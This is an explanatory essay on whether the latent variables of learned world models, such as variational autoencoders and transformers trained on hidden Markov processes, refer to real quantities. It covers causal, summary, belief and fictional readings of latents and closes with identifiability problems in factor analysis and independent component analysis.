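# Do the latent variables of learned world models refer to anything real?

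## Latent variables, world models and the question of reference

A latent variable is a quantity that appears in a statistical model but not in the data. The usual first example is intelligence, which nobody can measure directly and whose meaning people do not fully agree on. But the essay *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that different people's rankings of who is intelligent correlate highly, and that in some data sets a model with one hidden quantity accounts well for the correlations among many measurements.

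Neural networks now learn quantities of this kind from video, text and sensor readings, and use them to predict what comes next. Researchers often call such a network a world model. Nobody specifies what its latent variables should stand for, and it is not obvious that they stand for anything. In philosophy, the referent of a sign is the thing it is about, and reference is the relation between the two. The question is whether learned latent variables have referents in the physical or social world, and how anyone could tell.

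### A model of a moving ball

One example is a model that receives video of a ball moving across a screen. Its observables, the variables whose values it receives, are the pixels. Its latents, the variables whose values it has to infer, are two numbers. After training, one latent rises as the ball moves to the right and the other rises as the ball moves faster, so it is natural to call them position and speed.

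Fraccaro, Kamronn and colleagues (2017) built a model much like this in *A Disentangled Recognition and Nonlinear Dynamics Model for Unsupervised Learning*. They simulated 5,000 clips of a ball bouncing in a box, each 20 frames long, with 32 by 32 black-or-white pixels per frame. The ball moved in a plane, so its position takes two numbers and its velocity another two. To match, they gave the model a two-number code for each frame and a four-number state for the motion. From the video alone, the model learned to hold the velocity constant in the middle of the box, to reverse the horizontal part near the side walls and to reverse the vertical part near the top and bottom. Its position code lines up with the screen coordinates only after one rotates and stretches it.

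Speed needs a latent variable because no single frame contains it. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a swinging pendulum. Two numbers describe the pendulum's state completely, but a single camera frame, which records 49,152 values, is not enough to recover both. A ball's presence and position must also be inferred, because only light reaches a camera or an eye. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* therefore counts even a particular ball in plain view as a latent.

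Whether a variable is latent also depends on the agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a variable observable for an agent if the agent can observe it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. The ball's position is latent for the model of Fraccaro and colleagues but observable for the people who wrote the simulation.

### The formula, and what training rewards

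Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give the standard way of writing a model with latents:

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

For the ball, $x$ is the whole clip, every pixel of every frame, and $z$ is the ball's position and speed at the start, which determine the rest of the clip if nothing pushes the ball. The prior, $p(z)$, is the probability that the model assigns to each combination of position and speed before it receives any pixels. The term $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability of a given clip if the ball started with that position and speed. It is high for clips that show the ball in the right places and close to zero for the rest. The integral multiplies the two terms for every possible $z$ and adds up the results to give $p(x)$, the overall probability that the model assigns to the clip.

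$z$ appears only on the right-hand side of the equation, and the integral removes it before the model is compared with data. Two models with quite different latents can therefore assign the same probability to every clip, though statisticians have worked out which extra assumptions would let the data determine $z$. The prior also implies less about the world than it appears to. In most models of this type it is a bell curve centred on zero, which *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review of the field, describes as a modelling convention. Choosing it is not a claim that balls tend to start in the middle of the screen.

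Two learned maps do the work. The decoder runs from latents to observables: give it a position and a speed and it produces a probable clip. The encoder runs the other way, from a clip to the positions and speeds that could have produced it. In principle Bayes' rule would supply the encoder for free, as $p(z \mid x) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z)/p(x)$, but the integral in $p(x)$ is normally too hard to compute. The variational autoencoder, the design that Kingma and Welling introduced, therefore trains a second network, $q(z \mid x)$, to approximate the answer. Training adjusts both networks so as to raise the right-hand side of

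$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the decoder rebuilds the clip from the encoder's codes. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that if the decoder's noise is Gaussian, this amounts to penalising the squared error in the pixels. The second term measures how far the encoder's codes depart from the prior. Without it, the model could assign each clip its own narrow, remote region of latent space and reconstruct the clips well even if the codes had no order.

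The symbols in the inequality stand for pixels, codes and a prior, and none stands for the ball. The literature describes the encoder as approximating the "true" posterior, meaning the $p(z \mid x)$ implied by the model's own decoder and prior. The gap between the two sides of the inequality measures exactly how far the encoder is from this posterior. An encoder can match it perfectly while the latents correspond to nothing on the screen.

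Chen and colleagues kept this separation in their experiments. Their training score was the squared difference between predicted and real frames. Where they could also measure physical quantities such as angles, they used the measurements only afterwards, to evaluate the result. They could have trained on those measurements, but developers often don't have that option. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a drone with a camera and a laser scanner. The size and shape of the objects around it are latent for both the drone and its developers, and a training objective cannot depend directly on something the developers cannot observe.

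A match between latents and real quantities is still plausible. *Deep Variational Bayes Filters* (2016) describes a model of a ball in a box, with 256 pixels per frame and four latents. To see what the model had learned, the researchers laid a three-by-three checkerboard over the true box and plotted where its squares fell in the latent space. Two of the latents corresponded strongly to the ball's position in the box. Position is very useful for predicting pixels, which is a reason to expect this match, but confirming it still requires a comparison like this one.

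### Declared and discovered latents

In all these examples the designers decided in advance that the model would have latents, and where. (They did not always decide how many: Chen and colleagues estimated from a first trained network how many variables the system needed, and then gave a second network exactly that many.) Call such latents declared. Variational autoencoders have them, and so do Dreamer-style agents, a family of systems that learn by trial and reward. A Dreamer agent compresses its observations into a latent state, learns how that state changes under different actions, and improves its behaviour on imagined sequences of states. Joint-embedding predictors, an architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, have declared latents but no decoder back to pixels. They encode two parts of a scene, for instance earlier and later frames, and learn to predict the second code from the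 first. The error is then a distance between one latent and another, so even the pixels have dropped out of the score. (The designers also have to stop the encoder from giving every frame the same code, which would make prediction perfect and useless.)

Other latents emerge in networks without anyone designing them. The classic example is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. They had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that the activity of one unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best purpose-built systems of the time. Discovered latents are sometimes single units but more often directions in the network's activity. Researchers usually find them with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from that activity.

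*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that fits the discovered kind. A process turns the world into data, and a network turns the data into internal activity. The network contains a world model if some simple function of that activity gives the same answer as some simple description of the world that people can understand. With the sentiment neuron, the description is a human labeller's verdict on the review, and the function reads off one unit. The function must be simple because, if any function were allowed, one could compute almost anything from the activity and credit the network with a model of it.

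The formula above literally describes declared latents, but not discovered ones, although both are called "latent variables". A language model that predicts the next word has no prior over $z$ and no integral. Its internal activity is a fixed function of the text so far, so calling a direction in that activity a latent is already an interpretation. Researchers also label the two kinds at different stages. A declared latent starts without a name, and someone has to work out afterwards what it has come to encode. When looking for a discovered latent, researchers usually start with a name, such as "sentiment" or "the state of the board", and search the network for something that matches it. They therefore risk finding their own concept in a network that makes no use of it.

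### How loosely people use "world model"

The idea of an internal model is older than artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting on them. *Business World Model* (2026) continues the history with control theory, where Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and with Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1990 networks learned the dynamics of an environment instead of having a programmer write them in.

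There is little agreement today on what "world model" means. In *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a world model takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and produces the next state, $s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a)$. Its purpose is to simulate possibilities for an agent that has to choose among them. Li and colleagues leave actions out and ask only whether a network represents the current state. They look inside the network and disregard how well it performs, arguing that a program could predict every next board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of moves without containing any model of the game. They note that some well-known systems published under the name "world models" need not contain a world model by their criteria. A workable middle definition is a learned model that uses an internal state to predict observations, often under different actions.

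Xing and colleagues distinguish the true state of the world, $s$, from the "belief state", $\hat{s}$, that an encoder computes from sensor data. This distinction matters for reference because nearly every dispute about learned latents concerns what must hold for $\hat{s}$ to represent $s$.

### Predicting, tracking, referring, existing

Suppose someone reports that a network has a latent for the ball's speed. This could mean any of four things.

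It could mean that the latent helps prediction, so that scrambling it makes the predicted frames worse. This is a fact about the network and its data, and one can establish it without knowing that there is a ball. It doesn't show that the latent is indispensable. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of a die with unknown bias. One can model the rolls with a latent called "bias", or with no such latent and some complicated correlations between rolls, and the predictions will be the same.

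The claim that a latent variable refers to an object's speed could mean that the variable tracks the speed, in the sense that the two reliably vary together. Showing this requires knowing the speed from another source, such as the simulator's records or measurements with a ruler and a stopwatch.

It could also mean that the latent refers to the speed. Tracking is not enough for reference, for at least two reasons. First, a latent that tracks the ball's position tracks the position of a bright patch of pixels equally well, and also that of the ball's shadow if the lamp stays put. A latent that refers to the ball's position is about the ball and not the shadow. Second, reference allows for mistakes. If a reflection in the glass gives the "position" latent a value that doesn't match the ball's position, and the latent refers to that position, then the model has misrepresented it. If the latent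 merely tracks the position, the mismatch shows that the correlation is a little weaker than we thought, but it isn't an error.

Finally, the report could mean that speed exists independently of the model and would have had the same value if nobody had trained a network. A latent can fail this test however well entrenched it is. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* notes that a learner's observation variables have a fixed tie to the world, because inputs set them, while its latents need not correspond to anything. One could build an agent whose model describes the grid world of Conway's Game of Life and connect it to a light sensor and a motor in an office. It would predict badly, but it would be a valid Bayesian agent, with latents for things that are not in the room. A less artificial example is people who explain events by spirits. A latent can also refer to something that depends on the model.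 A bank's latent for creditworthiness, for instance, might refer to a standing that customers have only because the bank uses the model.

In the ball example, all four claims seem true together, which is probably why people slide from one to the next. Even there, the last two need some care. A physics engine generated the clips of the ball that Fraccaro and colleagues used, so their latents, if they refer to anything, most plausibly refer to a set of variables in that program.

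### Ontology

In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what exists. The word has a narrower meaning for learning systems. A comment under *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment* defines a Bayesian learner's ontology as its latent variables and their relations to the sense data and to each other. By this definition, the ball model's ontology consists of position, speed, the rule by which speed changes position, and the way both appear in the pixels. It includes shadows or lamps only if a latent variable represents them.

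Different learners can have different ontologies without disagreeing about anything observable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from two agents that make identical predictions but whose latents may be completely different, and they connect this with the indeterminacy that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. They think that in practice people and networks converge on similar concepts far more often than logic alone requires, citing as evidence that children learn new words from a handful of examples.

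Anyone who interprets a model already has an ontology, and has to decide how much of the model's ontology to add to it. Accepting an entity for every latent in every successful network would soon commit them to a very large number of entities, but if they accepted none, they would have to explain why a latent that nobody labelled consistently matches the ball's position.

Any learned latent raises three questions. Does it refer to anything, or does it only help with prediction? If it does refer, what makes its referent the ball's speed rather than one of the many other things that vary with that speed? And how much should someone who reads the model infer from it about what exists?

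## What a latent could stand for: a cause, a summary, a belief or a fiction

Whether a latent refers to anything depends partly on what kind of thing we expect it to refer to. The speed latent in the ball model could stand for something that helps cause the pixels. It could only summarize the pixels. It could record how probable each speed is, given the frames so far. Or it could stand for the speed of a ball that exists only in the model, as characters exist only in a novel. Each of these views has supporters, and some of the views are compatible.

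### Hidden causes

In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of perception, a generative model maps causes to sensory input, and a recognition model maps the input back to its causes. These are the decoder and the encoder, respectively, so for Friston the encoder's function is to infer what caused the pixels.

The formula for a latent variable model encourages this reading. The product $p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$ seems to describe a process in which an object's position and speed are set first and a clip is then produced from them. But the same product equals $p(x)\,p(z \mid x)$, which seems to describe a process that starts with the clip. The statistician Radford Neal accepts that the mathematics doesn't determine whether $z$ captures the causes of $x$, but he thinks the causal reading is often useful. He gives the example of a vision model in which $z$ is the position, orientation and velocity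 of an object and $x$ is the pixel values from a camera. If no forces act on the object, one can predict its later $z$ from its present $z$, but one can't predict the later pixels from the present pixels, which may not completely fix the object's position and don't contain its velocity. Neal adds that a camera never records the whole state of the world. The purpose of $z$ is to represent important features that one can't entirely infer from $x$, and to track one's uncertainty about them.

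This is a good reason to think that $z$ stands for something beyond the pixels, but a weaker reason to think that it stands for a cause. If the ball rolls steadily under a distant lamp, the position and velocity of its shadow also predict where the shadow will be later, even though the shadow's earlier position doesn't cause its later one.

### Can an abstraction cause anything?

There is an argument that the causal reading is wrong for every latent, even position and speed. It has three premises:

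1. The physical world consists of particles, forces and spacetime, and nothing else. Descriptions and other abstractions belong to a separate realm, and nothing in either realm acts on anything in the other.
2. Causes come before their effects.
3. A latent describes a state of the world at the same moment as the data, so it does not come before them.

It follows that $z$ does not cause $x$, for two reasons. A latent is not the kind of thing that can act on a pixel, and it comes after $x$. The centre of mass of a solid object illustrates the first reason. We can calculate it from the masses and positions of the particles, but there is nothing physically special at that point. It moves very predictably because the collisions inside the object cancel out, which makes it easy to mistake for one more physical thing. On this view, the physical state of the world causes the next physical state,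 $x$ is part of that state, and $z$ describes that state. An earlier $z$ causes a later $z$ only metaphorically.

The premises about time add little to the argument. Light takes about ten nanoseconds to travel three metres from a ball to a camera, so if $z$ is the ball's position ten nanoseconds before the light arrives, $z$ comes before the image. The argument then depends on the claim about two realms, which has its own problems.

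"$z$" can mean either the number that the encoder computes or the position that the number may stand for. The number doesn't cause the pixels, since the encoder computes it from them. But Friston and Neal claim that what the number stands for is a cause, and the argument has to show that a ball's position is as abstract as a number in a computer.

If the ball's position is an abstraction, pixel values are too. A pixel's value is the amount of light that reached a small square of a sensor during a short interval, rounded to the nearest step, and countless arrangements of photons give the same value. If this makes $x$ non-physical, nothing physical causes $x$ either, and the ball's earlier position is related to the pixels just as it is related to the ball's later position. Under the argument, we can say, at least as a metaphor, that the earlier position causes the later one, so we should also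 be able to say, in the same sense, that the ball's position causes the pixel values.

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation does not need the two realms. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if an intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, where an intervention is a change to $X$ that affects $Y$, if at all, only through $X$. $X$ does not have to be a variable of fundamental physics. In the simulation behind the clips of Fraccaro and colleagues, overwriting the ball's position and redrawing the frame would change the pixels, but overwriting the pixels would not move the ball. This asymmetry gives the direction of causation, which the probability formula leaves open. Overwriting the ball's speed would change later frames but not the current one, so speed, unlike position, causes only later frames.

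Total cholesterol is a standard example of a high-level variable that does less well. Raising either the harmful kind or the harmless kind raises the total, and the effect on the heart depends on which, so "raise total cholesterol" does not describe a single experiment. Moving a ball ten centimetres to the left gives nearly the same picture however one does it, but the effect of shifting its centre of mass depends on the method, since moving a loose weight inside a hollow ball might not change the picture at all. Someone who thinks that only fundamental forces really produce anything will reject Woodward's account altogether, but that disagreement is about causation in general and affects bricks and windows as much as latents.

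A classifier of handwritten digits can represent a cause of a scanned image, namely the digit the writer intended, without representing the pen, ink or scanner that helped produce it. The intended digit is a cause by Woodward's standard because the image would have been different had the writer intended a 7 instead of a 1. Leaving out the physical steps therefore doesn't rule out a causal reading of the classifier's latents. The causal reading does fail for some models. In diffusion models, a common type of image generator, the latents are pure noise. Changing the noise changes the generated picture, but no such noise produced the photographs used to train the model.

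### Summaries

People who accept the argument about two realms tend to conclude that latents are useful inventions and that we should judge them only by how well they predict. On this view, there is no true model for learning to discover.

In one respect the summary reading is obviously right. An encoder computes its latents from observations, so whatever else they are, they summarise those observations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives an exact condition for a summary that loses nothing of use. Let $X_{1:t}$ be the observations so far, and let $b_t = g(X_{1:t})$ be some quantity computed from them. The condition is that for every (bounded) function $f$ of the future observations,

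$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

This condition means that anyone who knows $b_t$ can predict the future as well as someone who remembers every past observation. Statisticians call such a $b_t$ a sufficient statistic. For a ball that moves predictably, the exact current position and velocity would meet the condition, and so would a complete recording of the clip so far. The condition only relates past observations to future ones, so a latent could meet it whether or not a ball, or anything else, lies behind the observations.

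A latent can summarise the data and also stand for a cause. The ball's position is a summary of the positions of an enormous number of atoms, and it passes Woodward's test. The average brightness of a frame, which is a summary of its pixels, fails the test because the only way to change it is to change the pixels. The summary reading therefore conflicts with the causal one only if it claims that latents summarise the data and stand for nothing further.

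### Beliefs about a state

When the ball rolls behind a pillar, it is in one definite place, but a good model will spread its probability over several. A latent that encodes this spread reflects the information available to the model and matches no property of the ball. Variational autoencoders have such quantities by design, since the encoder usually produces a mean and a variance for each latent, and the variance is not a feature of the ball. Researchers call a probability distribution over hidden states a belief state, a technical term that does not imply that networks have opinions.

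The idea is easiest to test in a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each jump. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and then starts again. An observer who doesn't know where the process is in its cycle begins with a probability of one third for each stage. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that came up 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So the observer now assigns a probability of two thirds to the random bit coming next and one third to the fixed 0. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random bit, so a 0 is certain to come next.

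In general, let $\eta$ be the row of probabilities that the observer gives to the hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix of probabilities for moving from one state to another while emitting $x$. Seeing $x$ changes the belief to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A belief contains more than a forecast of the next symbol. An observer who has just arrived and one who knows that the random bit is due both give even odds for the next symbol, but only the second knows that a 0 will follow it.

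In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. The network received only the symbols. A belief about the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. The researchers calculated the ideal belief for every input and used linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers in the network's final-layer activity. They found a plane on which the points formed the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It persisted when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the inputs and checked it on the rest, and it collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

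The fractal became the best-known picture from this work, but it doesn't distinguish a belief from a forecast. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the beliefs in Mess3 are linearly equivalent to the probabilities of the next symbol, so no linear probe can tell them apart. A second process in the 2024 experiment provides better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that records whether they differ. An observer can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that distances between points in the network's activity closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). They had to combine the activity of all the layers to find this, because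 no single layer contained the whole pattern.

They did not test whether the network computes its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that small transformers approximate Bayes' rule. The rule takes the symbols in order, with each new belief depending on the last, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. In Mess3, the transformer starts from the belief one would hold without evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, giving less weight to more distant ones. This produces a different fractal from the one Bayes' rule gives, and later processing in the network turns it into something close to the correct one.

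The experiments of 2024 used processes with three to five hidden states. Balcells and colleagues then tested six open language models not trained on such data. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models and fitted probes to the activity near the end of each sequence. The best probes recovered the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The team also edited the part of the activity that the probes had identified. Writing in the appropriate belief left the predictions about as good as before, while writing in an unrelated one made them much worse.

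The interventions matter because a probe can succeed even when the network is untrained. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states and could read the ideal beliefs from their activity with an $R^2$ of 0.78 to 0.93. But probes of untrained networks of the same design did almost as well, and a probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better, because the beliefs were already easy to compute from the input. This does not account for the 2024 result, where the pattern emerged only with training, but it shows that a probe can read a belief that the network has not learned to form.

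It is also unclear how far this applies to ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity had the right shape, and found 13 candidates. In five, a mixture of the features predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Only one of these five also stood out when Levinson used it to steer the model's output, and it seemed to concern whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

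### Beliefs about which states?

Even if a network encodes beliefs, we still have to ask what they are about. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences. They expect a network to form beliefs over the states of a minimal model, which may not be the one the experimenter programmed.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, describe sequences that would need infinitely many hidden states of the ordinary kind but only a few of a kind that resembles, or goes beyond, the states of quantum physics. Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind much of this work, reports that networks trained on such sequences represented beliefs over the few non-ordinary states and not over the ordinary ones. The networks had learned a compact way to organise the data,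 but this doesn't establish that they had detected a quantum object.

We should be similarly cautious about concluding that a process has separate parts because a network represents it that way. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the output of two automata that respond to each other. The networks kept the belief about each automaton in a separate subspace of their activity. When the researchers replaced one of these beliefs with one from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should be under the new belief. Here there really were two agents, but the paper also proves that one can describe any process with two streams of symbols as two agents in a feedback loop, whatever produced it.

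Transformers also seem biased towards such divisions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five independent processes into one stream of symbols in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). Representing a single belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, but the networks used about ten, which is what five separate beliefs require. Early in training, the networks divided the data this way even when the processes were not independent and the division made their predictions worse. So finding a separate latent for each part is only weak evidence that the world has those parts.

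The belief reading is compatible with the causal one. A belief about where the ball is can still be about the ball, and the ball's position can still be a cause of the pixels. But the belief reading adds a step between the latent and the world, so some features of the latent, such as the width of the spread, don't correspond to features of the ball.

### Fictions

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, describe a television that shows a video of an unfamiliar object, the "squirgle". A piece of code written for the occasion generated the video, and there is no real squirgle anywhere that it depicts. Viewers can still learn about the squirgle. They can recognise it when it reappears, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch that they had missed. Harry Potter is similar: there are facts to learn about him, and they help to predict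 what the next page will contain. (The authors introduce the example in order to argue that human values are fictional in the same sense.)

One could reply that the squirgle does refer to something, the code, just as Harry Potter might refer to a pattern in J. K. Rowling's brain. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the pattern in Rowling's brain, the words on the page and the lights on the screen are all physical symbols for something that is not in the physical world. The same could be said of the code.

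This creates a difficulty for the moving ball, because the clips used by Fraccaro and colleagues also came from a program. If the program's position variable is only another symbol for a ball that doesn't exist, then the model's position latents have no referent. But the variable has a definite value, changing it changes the pixels, and we can check whether the latents match it, so it meets most of what one could ask of a referent. The squirgle's code may well contain such variables too, for its shape and the scratch's location. If so, a viewer who takes the squirgle for an animal is wrong about what sort of thing it is, though perhaps right about where the scratch is.

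A commenter on the essay distinguishes three cases. In the first, a latent corresponds to something in the physical world, such as the position of a real ball. In the second, it corresponds to something in another world, which may be mathematical or imaginary, like that of the Harry Potter books. In the third, we can say only that it helps predict observations. The commenter is unsure where to put a fictional universe that someone has just made up, half remembers and keeps changing. A reply redefines the three cases by what would settle uncertainty about the latent: perfect knowledge of the physical world, perfect knowledge of some other world, or nothing.

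### The temperature of a gas

The same reply claims that, normally, no state of the world would completely settle a latent's value, and gives an example from physics. A simple model of a gas has one latent, the temperature $T$, and treats the particles' velocities as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance proportional to $T$. Even someone who measured every velocity exactly would not know $T$ exactly.

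Choose units in which the variance equals $T$, and let $v_1, \dots, v_N$ be the velocity components, three for each particle. The velocities enter the calculation only through their mean square, $A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i^2$, which is proportional to the average energy of the particles. The probability of the velocities, given $T$, is proportional to

$$T^{-N/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{N A}{2T}\right)$$

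With a vague prior proportional to $1/T$, Bayes' rule gives a distribution for $T$ that peaks near $A$. For large $N$, its standard deviation divided by its mean is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

The remaining uncertainty is about 14% with 100 components and about 0.14% with a million. A litre of air at room temperature has roughly $7 \times 10^{22}$ components, which reduces the uncertainty to about five parts in a trillion. But it never reaches zero, even though this toy world contains only particles and the observer knows everything about them.

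The calculation supports the conclusion that $T$ and $A$ are different quantities. It does not show that $T$ is unreal, even though a complete description of the world leaves its value open. $A$ is a fact about the particles, and the velocities fix it exactly. $T$ describes the distribution from which the velocities are drawn in the model, so it also bears on what they would have been on another occasion. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 52 times in 100 tosses has a heads frequency of exactly 0.52, but its probability of heads might still be 0.5.

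Whether $T$ corresponds to anything real depends on what lies outside the toy model. If the gas sits in a large tank of water and has reached the same temperature, then $T$ is the temperature of the water, which a thermometer can measure. The gas particles alone do not determine $T$, but the gas and the water together do. If the gas is completely isolated, physicists usually define its temperature from its total energy. The velocities then determine the temperature, and the model's $T$, as a separate quantity, corresponds to nothing. In practice the two quantities differ so little that it hardly matters which one a thermometer measures, but with only 100 velocity components the difference is easy to see.

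The reply adds that one can always move a latent from the third case to the second. If we imagine a program that stores $T$ as a variable and draws the velocities from it, the uncertainty disappears, because one could look the variable up. This is true, but the same move works for any latent, including the spirits that some people use to explain events. The move becomes informative when the program actually exists. Such a program existed for the clips of Fraccaro and colleagues. It ran on a physical computer, so anyone with perfect knowledge of the physical world would know the value of its position variable in every frame.

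## Why fitting the data does not settle what the latents are

Even if the ball model's latents do stand for something in the world, quite different latents can predict the same pixels equally well. Long before anyone trained a neural network on video, statisticians knew this problem from factor analysis, the classical method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many measurements.

### Turning the latents by 45 degrees

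Let $z_1$ be the ball's position at the start of a clip and $z_2$ its speed. Both are standardised, so that 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average, and they are independent and normally distributed. To keep the algebra short, replace the video with two readings: $x_1$ is the ball's measured position at the start, and $x_2$ is its measured position a moment later. Choose the moment so that one extra unit of speed carries the ball one extra unit of distance. Then

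$$x = Az + n, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $n$ is measurement noise. Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees, and rotate $A$ to compensate:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde z = Rz = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} z_1 + z_2 \\ z_2 - z_1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde A = AR^{\mathsf T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

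Because $R^{\mathsf T}R$ is the identity matrix, $\tilde A \tilde z = AR^{\mathsf T}Rz = Az$, so both models give the same readings for every ball. The new latents also satisfy the original assumptions. Their covariance is $RR^{\mathsf T} = I$, so they too are independent standard normals. The readings have a normal distribution with mean zero, which depends on $A$ only through $AA^{\mathsf T}$, and

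$$\tilde A \tilde A^{\mathsf T} = AR^{\mathsf T}RA^{\mathsf T} = AA^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

So $p(x)$ is the same, but the latents are now a sum and a difference. A ball that starts one unit to the right at average speed has $\tilde z = (0.71, -0.71)$. A ball that starts at the average position and moves one unit faster has $\tilde z = (0.71, 0.71)$. Both balls have the same $\tilde z_1$, so that latent alone can't be used to distinguish them.

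The latent $\tilde z_1$ still has a physical meaning. Position plus speed is where the ball will be at the later reading, so $\tilde z_1$ is the later position in different units. A model with a latent for where the ball starts and a model with a latent for where it ends up fit the data equally well. The other rotated latent, speed minus position, has no everyday name, but the model predicts just as well with it.

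Collecting more clips doesn't help, because the readings give only three numbers, two variances and a covariance, while $A$ has four unknown entries. More clips make those three numbers more precise but don't add a fourth. Any other angle would have worked as well as 45 degrees.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define the property that is missing here. A model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable if

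$$P_{\theta_1}(x) = P_{\theta_2}(x) \text{ for all } x \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

They give the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two.

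In practice, researchers accept a weaker property, identifiability up to some set of harmless changes. Switching a position latent from centimetres to inches is harmless, for example. Rotation is less harmless because it changes which quantity each latent tracks. Variational autoencoders also have this problem, since their usual prior is the same bell curve and a flexible decoder can undo any rotation of the codes. Fraccaro and colleagues had to rotate and stretch their model's position code before it lined up with the screen.

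### Curved mixtures

Part of the problem comes from assuming that the latents are normally distributed. Points drawn from two independent standard normals form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. If position and speed were instead spread evenly between two limits, the cloud would be a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would stand it on one corner. The rotated latents would no longer be independent, because whenever one is at its limit the other must be zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this. It assumes that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian and that the observations are a linear mixture of them. Under those assumptions, the data determine the latents except for their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

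Pixels are not a linear mixture of simple quantities such as position. Moving the ball a centimetre brightens some pixels and darkens others, and the next centimetre affects different ones. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that for arbitrary mixtures there are always infinitely many solutions.

The proof relies on a construction that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarises. For any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can build a function $g(x_1, x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. The conditional percentile does the job:

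$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

If $x_1$ is a person's height and $x_2$ their weight, $g$ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. Tall people are heavier on average, but at every height a tenth of people are in the top tenth for that height, so $g$ is independent of height. Height and $g$ together determine weight. Judged by independence alone, height could therefore be one of the hidden sources of the data, but if we swapped height and weight in this construction, weight would qualify instead.

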